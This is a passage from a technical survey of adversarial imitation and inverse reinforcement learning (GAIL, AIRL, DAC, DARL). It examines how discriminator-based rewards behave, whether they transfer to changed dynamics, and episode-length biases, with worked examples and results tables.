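For the third step, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies in each round. Unlike the KL penalty in RLHF, this limit lets the policy end up far from where it began, provided the discriminator is updated along the way. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned that training a generator too much without updating the discriminator could make the generator produce only a few kinds of output.

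Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. They trained an expert on each task's true reward, recorded demonstrations of about 50 steps each, and hid the reward from the learners. They compared GAIL with behaviour cloning and with two methods from Ho, Gupta and Ermon's earlier paper, feature expectation matching and game-theoretic apprenticeship learning, which both use weighted sums of features. The table gives average true returns on six of the tasks when the learners had the smallest set of demonstrations.

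| Task | Demonstrations | Behaviour cloning | Feature matching | Game-theoretic | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 | 72 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Walker | 4 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 | 9,575 |

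GAIL's advantage over cloning was greatest on HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. On Humanoid, cloning still trailed GAIL with 240 demonstrations, scoring 5,661. Cloning did better than GAIL on Reacher, where a simulated arm moves to a target. With four demonstrations, cloning scored −11 and GAIL scored −67, worse than a random policy's −43. An entropy bonus, which Ho and Ermon used only on this task, raised GAIL's score to −32.

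GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. On Humanoid, the smallest set of demonstrations contained about 4,000 steps, while the policy took 75 million steps during training. Ho and Ermon found that the amount of interaction was comparable to what TRPO had needed to train the experts on the true reward.

All these scores measure the policy. Ho and Ermon did not freeze a final discriminator and train a new policy on it, so their results don't show whether the learned reward was any good. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) noted that Ho and Ermon had deliberately bypassed the IRL step and had not analyzed the reward.

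### A score that fades as imitation succeeds

Part of the answer to that question follows from the formula for D*. Suppose an expert turns left at a junction 20% of the time and right 80% of the time. The table shows the reward a perfect discriminator would give the policy for turning left, depending on how often the policy does so.

| Policy turns left | D for turning left | Logit | Reward, −log(1 − D) |
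|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 3.00 | 3.04 |
| 5% | 0.80 | 1.39 | 1.61 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.33 | −0.69 | 0.41 |

The reward falls from 3.04 to 0.41 even though the junction, the action and the expert are the same in every row. A high reward means only that the policy currently turns left less often than the expert. When the policy turns left 20% of the time, D is 0.5 for both turns, so both get the same reward of 0.69.

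Freezing this discriminator early would lead the policy to match the expert much less closely. When the policy turns left 1% of the time, a left turn earns a reward of 3.04 and a right turn 0.59. A policy trained to the end on those fixed rewards would always turn left. Its average reward would rise from 0.62 to 3.04, while its rate of left turns would go from 19 percentage points below the expert's to 80 points above it. This over-optimization happens even with a perfect discriminator and unlimited data. If the discriminator kept learning and the policy took small enough steps, the reward for turning left would shrink as left turns became more common, and the policy could settle at the expert's 20%.

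Freezing the discriminator at the end of successful training fails for a different reason. It outputs 0.5 wherever the expert goes, so a new policy can't learn from it to prefer the expert's actions there. Fu and colleagues say this is why GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward. In places that neither the expert nor the trained policy visits, the formula for D* becomes 0/0, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that the discriminator needn't be defined there. A new policy that started at random could spend much of its early training in such places, where its scores would be arbitrary. The output of a real network trained for a limited time won't be exactly constant, so the final discriminator may retain some useful information, but the derivation doesn't guarantee this.

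An output near 0.5 doesn't prove that imitation has succeeded, either. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) reports a GAIL run on a game played with a peg and a ball. The discriminator classified 55–60% of examples correctly and had a loss of about 0.68, close to the 0.69 of a classifier that always outputs 0.5, but the policy played badly. Probing the discriminator showed that it had picked out a useful feature, the distance between peg and ball. However, the differences in its scores were small, and the policy had not exploited them.

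The reward also depends on how the designer converts the log-ratio ℓ = log(ρ_E / ρ_π) into a score. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) compares several conversions. GAIL's reward equals log(1 + exp(ℓ)), while a method called FAIRL uses −ℓ · exp(ℓ). In the first row of the table, GAIL gives a left turn 3.04 and FAIRL gives it about −60, although both methods are designed to match the same expert. FAIRL gives small rewards for doing something slightly more often than the expert and large penalties for doing it much less often. Chirra and colleagues used a language model to search for better conversions, judging each one by how closely the resulting policy matched the expert, without measuring whether the reward described the task. The best conversion they found outperformed the human-designed ones on tasks outside the search.

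A reward model in RLHF estimates something that stays the same when the policy changes, although it may estimate it badly where it has no data. If raters compared left turns with right turns, the Bradley–Terry scores that best fit their answers would be the same whether the policy turned left 1% or 40% of the time. GAIL's discriminator estimates a comparison with the current policy, so it becomes outdated as the policy changes, even if it was exactly right before. The imitation result therefore predicts trouble for frozen discriminators, but it doesn't show that a frozen reward model must fail. Applying it to reward models requires a separate argument about their errors.

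### Putting the policy's probability into the discriminator

The part of the log-ratio that moves is log ρ_π, and developers often know the policy's probabilities already. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, used this fact to design a discriminator that contains a lasting reward. Their discriminator judges a whole path τ. Writing q(τ) for the policy's probability of producing the path and R(τ) for a learned function, they set

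D(τ) = [exp(R(τ)) / Z] / [exp(R(τ)) / Z + q(τ)].

The discriminator's logit is R(τ) − log Z − log q(τ). An ordinary discriminator must learn the whole logit and relearn it whenever the policy changes. Here the designer supplies log q(τ), so the network only learns R and the constant Z. In the best discriminator, exp(R(τ)) / Z equals the expert's probability of the path, whatever the policy does.

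If each turn at the junction counts as a complete path, the correct value of R − log Z for turning left is log 0.2, or −1.61, in every row of the table. The logit still falls from 3.00 to 0 as left turns rise from 1% to 20%, but only because −log q falls from 4.61 to 1.61. Anyone who wants a reward afterwards can drop −log q and keep R.

The expression exp(R(τ)) / Z is an energy-based model, meaning that each trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, R(τ). It is also the maximum entropy model of an expert, and Finn and colleagues prove that training this GAN is equivalent to guided cost learning. The Z that best fits the discriminator is the estimate that guided cost learning computes from weighted samples. With that Z, updating the discriminator changes R in the same direction as fitting the maximum entropy model to the demonstrations. If the policy's reward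 is the logit of D, log D − log(1 − D), its average equals the average of R plus the policy's entropy, minus a constant. GAIL's discriminator does not include the policy's probability, so Finn and colleagues write that its reward "remains implicit within the discriminator and cannot be recovered".

This policy objective has the same form as RLHF's, which also adds the policy's entropy to a function that doesn't refer to the current policy. A reward model is therefore closer to R than to GAIL's D. Finn and colleagues suggested trying their method on language, since autoregressive models, which generate text one token at a time, can provide the probabilities it needs.

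However, R is stable only at the optimum. The discriminator learns from paths produced by the expert and by the policies trained so far, so R's values on other paths depend on how the network extrapolates. Even a perfect R scores whole paths, so how to divide the reward among individual steps remains as ambiguous as before.

The design was also hard to use. Finn and colleagues ran no experiments in this paper, and when Fu and colleagues implemented the method a year later, it failed on all but the simplest of four tasks. On a simulated four-legged robot it scored 461, against 1,359 for GAIL. The discriminator easily overfitted to whole paths and gave the policy a poor signal, so AIRL's discriminator classifies single steps instead. Finn and colleagues had expected that making the best discriminator independent of the policy might also stabilize training. Orsini and colleagues, who trained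 more than 500,000 agents to compare design choices, found that adding the policy's log-probability to a single-step discriminator made imitation significantly worse, mainly when the learning algorithm reused experience from older policies.

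## From 2017: adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and whether its rewards transfer

A policy learned by imitation is useful only where the expert's way of acting still works. A reward could be useful more widely, because a new policy can train on it under new conditions. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) give the example that a reward learned from one car's driving in one city might be used to train a policy for another car in another city. Fu and colleagues designed AIRL to produce rewards of this kind.

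### From whole paths to single steps

AIRL uses the discriminator formula of Finn, Christiano and colleagues, but applies it to one step at a time instead of a whole path:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)].

Here π(a | s) is the current policy's probability of the action, and f is a learned function. Training alternates between D and the policy as in GAIL, but the policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D). Substituting the formula for D turns this reward into

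f(s, a) − log π(a | s).

The policy therefore learns to maximize f plus its own entropy, as in the path version. Fu and colleagues prove that this version also matches maximum entropy IRL, provided the policy is already optimal for the current f.

When imitation succeeds, D is 0.5, so exp(f(s, a)) must equal π_E(a | s), the expert's probability of the action. To interpret this, let Q(s, a) be the total the expert can expect after taking action a in state s, and V(s) the total it can expect in s before choosing. Both totals include the entropy of later choices, and V also includes the entropy of the choice at s. A maximum entropy expert takes action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), which gives

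f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The difference Q − V is the advantage of the action. For the expert who turns left at a junction 20% of the time, f converges to log 0.2 (−1.61) for a left turn and log 0.8 (−0.22) for a right turn.

The drawback of judging single steps is that the best f changes with the policy until training converges. In the path version, the correct R was the same whatever the policy did. In AIRL, the best f before convergence is log π_E(a | s) plus the log of the ratio of the expert's visit frequency at state s to the policy's. If the expert reaches the junction twice as often as the policy, the best f for a left turn is log 0.4, or −0.92. It reaches log 0.2, or −1.61, only once the policy visits the junction as often as the expert.

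### Why the advantage does not transfer

The function f is now the log-policy, which only describes the expert's behaviour. It gives an action a high value because the expert favoured that action, and the expert's preference depended on where the action led. If roadworks swapped the destinations of the two turns, f would still give the right turn the higher value. Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled with the dynamics.

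A small example shows how this can go wrong. From a starting state S, the policy can go left to L or right to R, and either one leads to a goal worth 1, with no discounting. Potential shaping with a potential of 5 at L and 0 elsewhere gives the following rewards.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| S to L | 0 | 5 |
| L to goal | 1 | −4 |
| S to R | 0 | 0 |
| R to goal | 1 | 1 |

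Both routes total 1 under either reward, so we cannot tell from the expert's choices which reward is correct. Suppose someone blocks the way out of L, and we train a new policy on the shaped rewards. Going left and waiting gives a total reward of 5 without reaching the goal, while going right and reaching the goal gives 1, so the new policy goes left.

This is consistent with the 1999 theorem that shaping is safe under any dynamics, because the learned reward is no longer genuine shaping once the dynamics change. With discounting, genuine shaping would subtract a little reward for each step a policy waited at L, and these deductions would eventually cancel the bonus for going there. But a learned reward that depends only on the state and the action isn't recalculated for the new dynamics. It still gives 5 points for "left" and −4 for "leave L", so a policy that never leaves L never loses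 the 4 points.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

AIRL's remedy is to divide f into two learned functions:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function h acts as a potential, so it can absorb the shaping, and g is left to represent the reward. Only g is kept for later use. The split works because the advantage has the same form when the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward r depends only on the state. The expert's expected total after an action is then r(s) + γV(s′), and subtracting V(s) gives

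r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

Under a further condition on the dynamics, the two expressions agree everywhere only if g equals r and h equals V, up to constants. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers the economics and machine learning literatures together, states the guarantee for the same case of deterministic dynamics and a state-only reward.

In the blocked-route example, g(S) is the same whether the policy goes left or right, so it cannot give 5 points for "left" and none for "right". Any extra points for being at L would raise the total for the left route, and the expert would stop treating the two routes as equal.

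### What the theorems require

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of those dynamics. They prove two theorems for true rewards that depend only on the state. First, a learned reward is disentangled for all dynamics if it depends only on the state and reproduces the expert's policy in a suitable training environment. Conversely, a learned reward that depends on the action or the next state cannot be disentangled for all dynamics.

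The proof of the converse uses an environment with three states. From S, action a leads to A, which has a reward of 1, and action b leads to B, which has a reward of −1. Both states lead back to S. A reward function that gives 1 for action a and −1 for action b produces the same behaviour. But if the two actions swap destinations, a policy trained on this reward keeps choosing a, which now leads to B.

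A "suitable" environment meets the decomposability condition, which requires every state to be linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if both are linked to a third state. The blocked-route example fails the condition because S leads to both L and R, but no state leads to both L and the goal, so even a state-only reward can mislead there. Suppose g is −5 at S, 5 at L or R, and 1 at the goal. Both routes still total 1, but once the way out of L is blocked, a policy can wait there and collect 5 points at every step.

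Letting the expert wait in any state during training would solve the problem. The expert could then either stay in L or move to the goal. Under this g, an expert who moved on would give up 5 points a step, which would rule this g out. Fu and colleagues mention the same remedy.

The theorem holds for deterministic dynamics, but with random dynamics the condition is too weak, because chance alone can create the links. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe an environment with two states, one worth 1 and the other 0, where every action leads to the worthless state with probability 75%. Either state can lead to both, so decomposability holds. But the actions make no difference, so the expert's behaviour gives no information about the reward, and the true reward with its sign reversed fits perfectly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,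 give another counterexample, with three states. The original proof assumes that all the states an action might lead to have equal potentials, but with random dynamics only the average potentials for different actions have to match.

Text generation has deterministic transitions, but restricting the reward to states would achieve nothing there. AIRL's remedy relies on a distinction between the state and the actions that led to it, and in text generation the state is the whole text so far, which records every action the policy has taken.

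### The experiments of 2017

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 for any action taken in one particular state. The state-only version recovered this reward up to a constant, while a version whose g could also depend on the action recovered a shaped advantage. The researchers then drew new random dynamics and trained new policies on each reward. Policies trained on the state-only reward behaved optimally, while those trained on the other did only marginally better than random.

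In a second test, a point had to get round a wall in a small maze to reach a goal. The way round was on the left during training and on the right afterwards. State-only AIRL was the only method whose reward consistently led new policies to the goal. The rewards that could depend on actions favoured the old path, which the wall now blocked.

The hardest test used a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. The expert ran with four working legs, and Fu and colleagues then disabled and shrank the two front ones. The table gives average true returns over five runs. GAN-GCL is Fu and colleagues' name for the path-based method of Finn, Christiano and colleagues.

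| What was transferred to the disabled ant | True return |
|---|---|
| Nothing: new policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| State-only AIRL reward | 130.3 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state only | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state and action | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy | −58.8 |

The policy trained on AIRL's reward learned to turn the ant to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, although the expert had run sideways. Imitating the expert's movements could not have produced this gait, so the reward must have captured something about the task. But the policy earned only about two fifths of the return possible with the true reward.

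The comparisons in the table are weaker than they look. GAN-GCL had already failed on the ant with four working legs, so its failure here is little evidence about transfer. For GAIL, Fu and colleagues transferred the policy, not the discriminator, and a gait for four legs unsurprisingly fails on two. They also made g a linear function in the robot and maze tests, and used a neural network only for h. A linear function can make far fewer kinds of strange errors than a large neural network, so the result is only weak evidence about reward models built from language models.

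Restricting the reward to states also has a drawback when nothing changes between training and use. Fu and colleagues measured it on four standard tasks, with 50 demonstrations for each.

| Task | GAIL | AIRL, state and action | AIRL, state only | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −226.0 | −204.7 | −221.5 | −179.6 |
| Ant | 1,358.7 | 1,238.6 | 1,089.3 | 1,537.9 |
| Swimmer | 140.2 | 139.1 | 136.4 | 141.1 |
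| Half-Cheetah | 1,642.8 | 1,839.8 | 891.9 | 1,811.2 |

AIRL imitated about as well as GAIL without the restriction, but with it the return on Half-Cheetah fell by about half, from 1,839.8 to 891.9. The usual reward for this task penalizes the effort of each action, which a function of the state alone cannot do, and this may explain part of the drop. The assumption that makes transfer possible can therefore exclude the true reward.

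### Rewards that fit only the latest policy

An appendix to the AIRL paper describes a problem that the theorems do not cover. IRL methods often learn a reward that explains behaviour only near the current policy, because the discriminator loses what it learned about earlier policies. Fu and colleagues say this makes the final reward hard to optimize from scratch. To reduce the effect, they trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one.

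This 2017 remark resembles a useful prediction about RLHF, although the mismatch there is usually reversed. AIRL's final discriminator was trained on behaviour from late in training and is then used to train a new policy, whereas a frozen reward model was trained on early behaviour and has to score later behaviour. In both cases the remedy is to train the reward on the kind of behaviour it will score.

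Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, trained GAIL on HalfCheetah and saved the discriminator every five rounds. Separately, they trained a policy on the true reward and recorded its behaviour as it improved. The early discriminators were good at telling poor behaviour from the expert's. Those saved near convergence had lost this ability and scored poor behaviour higher than good behaviour. A new policy trained on one of them would start out with misleading rewards.

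Their method, DARL, averages the rewards from all the saved discriminators. It also addresses the dependence on dynamics without assuming a state-only reward. A separate network encodes each state and action before the discriminator receives them, and training removes as much information about the next state from the code as possible, so the discriminator has little information from which to build a shaping term.

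Luo and colleagues trained rewards under normal gravity, then used them to train new policies while gravity varied from run to run between about half and nearly twice its normal strength. The table gives the proportion of policy updates for which the policy's scores under the learned reward and the true reward moved in the same direction.

| Task | GAIL | AIRL, state and action | AIRL, state only | DARL |
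|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| Hopper | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Walker | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

Random guessing would score about 0.5, so state-only AIRL was hardly better than chance on three tasks and worse on the fourth. Policies trained on DARL's reward did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward, while those trained on the other rewards failed to learn. One weakness of the measure is that each reward was tested on the updates of a policy trained on that same reward, so the methods were not compared on the same behaviour.

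Both parts of DARL helped. Without the encoding step, DARL could train a new policy on HalfCheetah under the original gravity but not under changed gravity. Larger ensembles generally did better than small ones.

However, averaging cannot turn GAIL's discriminators into a correct reward. Suppose a policy is learning to imitate the expert who turns left 20% of the time, and someone saves perfect discriminators when the policy turns left 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the time. Their average reward is 1.61 for a left turn and 0.63 for a right turn, so a new policy fully trained on this average would always turn left. Averaging helps a new policy find roughly the right behaviour, which may be enough for a robot that only has to run, but it doesn't recover how often the expert chose each action.

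### Is the optimizer to blame?

Zhang and colleagues defend AIRL by attributing its reported poor transfer to the reinforcement learning algorithm inside it. They compare proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns only from the current policy's behaviour, with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience and adds a bonus for entropy. They prove that if AIRL uses SAC, the reward it recovers contains an extra term that depends on the policy, and hence on the training dynamics.

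The proof assumes that the expert maximized its reward alone, but AIRL's derivation assumes that the expert also valued entropy. If the expert and the learner value entropy equally, the extra term cancels. SAC's trouble may have a simpler cause, which is that AIRL's reward already includes −log π(a | s), so adding SAC's bonus counts the policy's entropy twice.

The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. Zhang and colleagues learned rewards with PPO and then trained new policies on them with SAC, in three maze tests and two ant tests, one of which doubled the length of the legs. In all five tests, these policies did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward, while rewards learned with SAC transferred badly. Six versions of the reward, saved at different points late in training, all worked consistently well in both the mazes and the ant tests, so the result did not depend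 on stopping at one particular point.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Luo and colleagues, who also learned AIRL's rewards with PPO but found them close to useless. They also trained the new policies with PPO, which Zhang and colleagues found less effective than SAC. But PPO did well on DARL's reward in the same environments, so a weak optimizer cannot fully explain the difference. The studies also changed the environments in different ways, and a change in gravity affects every movement while a different wall affects only some routes. AIRL's rewards evidently can transfer, but whether they do depends on details not covered by its theory.

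In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) make the same recommendation for a different reason. They argue that algorithms that reuse old experience must reweight it, and that the weights make learning unstable. Standard SAC does not use such weights, so this argument does not explain its failures.

They also propose replacing decomposability with a condition on P, the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the expert's policy. P − I, where I is the identity matrix, must have rank one less than the number of states. This means that wherever the expert starts, it must end up in the same state or group of states. They use random matrix theory to prove that a large matrix drawn at random almost certainly meets the condition. They conclude that AIRL's framework is not responsible for poor transfer.

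The blocked-route example is a counterexample. The expert always ends at the goal, so the rank condition holds, yet the reward of −5 at S and 5 at L or R fits the expert and fails once L has no exit. The proof averages over the expert's actions, which discards the comparisons between actions that could have exposed such a reward. The random matrices also differ from most real environments because they let every state lead directly to every other. The result extends to some blocked moves, but in the paper's maze simulation the favourable pattern weakened as the barriers grew wider.

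*oIRL* (2020) also aims to improve transfer, but by dividing the task instead of changing the optimizer. It learns several sub-policies, called options, each with its own state-only reward. On an ant with one shortened leg, it scored 167.1 with four options, against 134.3 for ordinary AIRL and 335.4 for training on the true reward. When the legs were twice as long, both methods scored far below the true reward's 142.9, with AIRL at −11.6 and oIRL at 4.7 at best. These experiments transferred the trained policies directly and never trained a new policy on the learned rewards, so they show that options can make a policy more adaptable, but not whether the rewards were any better.

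### Learning from more than one environment

Observing the expert under several different dynamics can remove the ambiguity, even without the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. Earlier results assumed perfect knowledge of the expert's policy in each environment, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the same conditions can fail badly when the learner has only a finite number of demonstrations.

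They add a second environment to the one where actions make no difference, and in it a single action slightly raises the chance of staying in the worthless state. A learner with perfect knowledge would notice that the expert slightly avoids this action, and could rule out the reversed reward. A learner with a finite sample could easily miss the difference, and the reversed reward would look nearly right in both environments. In a third environment, where a policy can choose to remain in the valuable state, a policy trained on the reversed reward learns to leave.

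Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how much two environments differ, not just whether they differ. Each environment has its own set of shaping changes that leave the expert's behaviour the same, which can be pictured as a plane in the space of all rewards. Two nearly correct fits confine the reward to a small region when the angle between the planes is wide, but when the planes almost coincide, the region is long and thin and may contain very bad rewards at its far end. When the angle is small, the bound on the transfer error grows roughly as one over the square of the angle, so halving the angle roughly quadruples the bound.

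A reward learned from experts in two sufficiently different environments transfers to any dynamics if the fit is good enough in both. When there is only one environment, transfer is guaranteed only to dynamics close to the original. In experiments in a small grid world where wind pushed the agent off course, rewards transferred better when the two experts had faced stronger winds from different directions, which agrees with the theory.

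The guarantees are too loose to use as a practical check. For an expert with four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound includes a factor of 4¹², or about 17 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are worst-case and tend to be large.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environment in which it watches the expert. It picks the one expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They prove that the error in a new environment is made up of a part that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate and a part that comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments can reveal. More demonstrations from those environments cannot reduce the second part.

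Villin and colleagues tested this on random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each learner 100 demonstrations and measured its largest shortfall from the expert's performance across 1,000 unseen environments. They used two kinds of training set, one in which the ten environments all differed from each other to a similar degree and one in which the differences were uneven. The table shows the shortfalls multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

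| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, environments chosen by the learner | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

With demonstrations from only one environment, inferring a reward worked worse than copying the expert's actions. GAIL did worst, which fits the view that its discriminator is not a reusable reward. The rewards in this experiment could depend on actions, so the experiment doesn't test the state-only version of AIRL. The problems were also small enough to solve without neural networks.

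In a second experiment, the learner could choose among 100 mazes, and it often chose mazes where the expert could not reach any goal. With no goal to reach, the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the ordinary squares are worth the same. When the learner chose its mazes, it needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy it got from 100 when it took the mazes in turn.

Transfer remains difficult for larger simulated robots. Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026), in *ConTraIRL*, call it unreliable for combinations of dynamics and goal that the demonstrations did not include. Their method learns separate representations of the dynamics and the goal so that it can recombine them. It outperformed earlier methods on unseen combinations but still needed limited supervision from the new setting.

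## 2018 to 2021: how discriminators go wrong as rewards

Most of the failures described so far appeared after someone froze a discriminator or trained a new policy on its output. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers found that a discriminator can also fail as a reward for the policy that trains alongside it. The reward may have the wrong sign for the task, depend on irrelevant details, or contain errors that the policy can exploit.

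### Rewards for staying and rewards for leaving

GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive, and the policy earns nothing after an episode ends, so every extra step raises its total. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that this rewards a policy for prolonging the episode. Another common choice, log D, is always negative, so it rewards a policy for ending the episode early. AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative.

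Suppose an expert finishes a task in 10 steps and the time limit is 100. The table gives the total undiscounted reward for four behaviors.

| Behaviour | Steps | D at each step | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish as the expert does | 10 | 0.5 | 6.9 | −6.9 | 0 |
| Make a clumsy attempt | 10 | 0.3 | 3.6 | −12.0 | −8.5 |
| Loiter until time runs out | 100 | 0.1 | 10.5 | −230.3 | −219.7 |
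| Quit at once | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.3 | −2.2 |

Under the positive reward, loitering earns more than finishing, even though the discriminator assigns a 90% probability that each loitering step came from the policy. Under the negative reward, quitting earns the most. AIRL's reward favours finishing only for a policy that can already finish as the expert does. A policy that is still clumsy loses 8.5 by trying to finish and only 2.2 by quitting. Kostrikov and colleagues say this is common early in training, when the discriminator can easily distinguish the policy from the expert.

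Keeping the discriminator up to date doesn't remove the bias. In an example from the same paper, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while the policy returns from state 2 to state 1 once before reaching the goal. A perfect discriminator for that policy gives D = 0.5 for the step from 1 to 2, 0 for the step back and 2/3 for the step to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the detour earns 2.44, while the direct route earns 1.78.

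This is consistent with the proof that GAIL matches the expert's behaviour. Orsini and colleagues note that the link between these rewards and the divergences they minimize depends on all episodes having the same length. The discriminator compares the proportions of different steps, which don't show how many steps there were.

The bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant output of 0.5 and trained a policy on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. Without any demonstrations, the policy scored about 1,000 points, a third of the expert's score and more than behaviour cloning achieved. Some of GAIL's early success on such tasks may therefore have come from the sign of its reward. The sign can't explain GAIL's success on HalfCheetah, where episodes have a fixed length.

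Small differences in code can reverse the bias. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two tests in which the agent can either keep moving between two states or end the episode. Every step is worth +1 in the first test and −1 in the second. Two common implementations of GAIL matched the expert on the first test and did worse than a random policy on the second. A third succeeded on the second test and failed on the first.

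### Giving the end of an episode a reward

Kostrikov and colleagues traced the problem to an unstated assumption that the reward after an episode ends is zero. When an episode ends in their algorithm, DAC, the agent moves into an artificial absorbing state, which leads only to itself. The discriminator is trained on this state in both the expert's data and the policy's, and learns a reward for it as for any other state. In the example above, an expert-like policy would then earn 0.69 for each of its 10 steps and each of the 90 that follow, or 69.3 in total, compared with 10.5 for loitering.

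They tested the fix on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. With 600 human demonstrations, the positive reward failed completely without the absorbing state, while DAC quickly learned to imitate the people. The same mistake reappeared later in IQ-Learn, a method without a separate discriminator. *LS-IQ* (2023) found that IQ-Learn's agent did not reach the goal consistently because the method treated absorbing states as worth zero.

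The fix has a weakness when an episode can end in more than one way. In the example, a policy that quits at once earns 0.1 for that step and 0.69 for each of the 99 absorbing steps. Its total of 68.7 is barely less than the 69.3 for doing the task, because most of the reward now comes from the steps after the episode ends. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) made this objection and tested it in five small grid worlds. In two of them, Empty and DoorKey, an episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal. In the other three, it can also end in failure, such as when the agent opens the wrong door or touches lava. The table gives success rates.

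| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive, −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative, log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant negative, log 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| DAC | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral, log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

Jena and colleagues call the preference for staying in an episode survival bias and the preference for ending it termination bias. They recommend AIRL's reward, which they call neutral because it can penalize a loop as well as reward it. In GoToDoor, where only one of four doors counts as success, DAC's 26% success rate is about what an agent would get by choosing a door at random. An agent trained with a constant negative reward and no demonstrations solved Empty every time, so success there is not evidence of imitation.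 But the evidence against DAC is limited, because the researchers used their own version of the algorithm and only three training runs per method.

They also prove that looping can increase a policy's return under a positive reward but not under a neutral one. Suppose the discriminator gives a positive reward R for each of the expert's actions and zero for anything else. If the discount factor exceeds about 0.618, a policy earns more by looping just before the goal than by reaching it. At a discount factor of 0.99, the loop is worth about 50 times as much as the final step. If all other actions earn −R instead of zero, looping never earns more than reaching the goal.

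However, the proof assumes that rewards and penalties are equally large, and a real discriminator does not balance them. A perfect discriminator's logit is log(ρ_E / ρ_π), which averages −KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E) over the policy's own behaviour. This average is negative until the policy matches the expert and zero once it does, so the neutral reward is never positive on average. Chirra and colleagues found that AIRL's reward did poorly on a set of small arcade games, probably because agents ended episodes early to avoid negative rewards. Most of the logits they measured while training GAIL and their own method were between −1 and 0.

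The reward function their search found is always positive but falls steeply for behaviour unlike the expert's. In the first example it would give 2.5 for finishing and 0.12 for loitering, but a policy could still gain by looping through states the expert visits. None of these formulas suits every task, because the right episode length depends on the task, not on how closely each step resembles the expert's.

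### When the discriminator recognizes the expert by irrelevant details

A discriminator only has to tell two sets of data apart, and the easiest way may have nothing to do with skill. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) explain why this gets worse as training succeeds. At first the policy behaves badly, so the discriminator can tell it from the expert by its behaviour. As the policy improves, this becomes harder, and the discriminator relies more on other differences, such as brightness or where objects stood at the start. The policy cannot change these, so its reward stays low whatever it does. An image generator in a GAN has an easier task because it controls every pixel that the discriminator sees.

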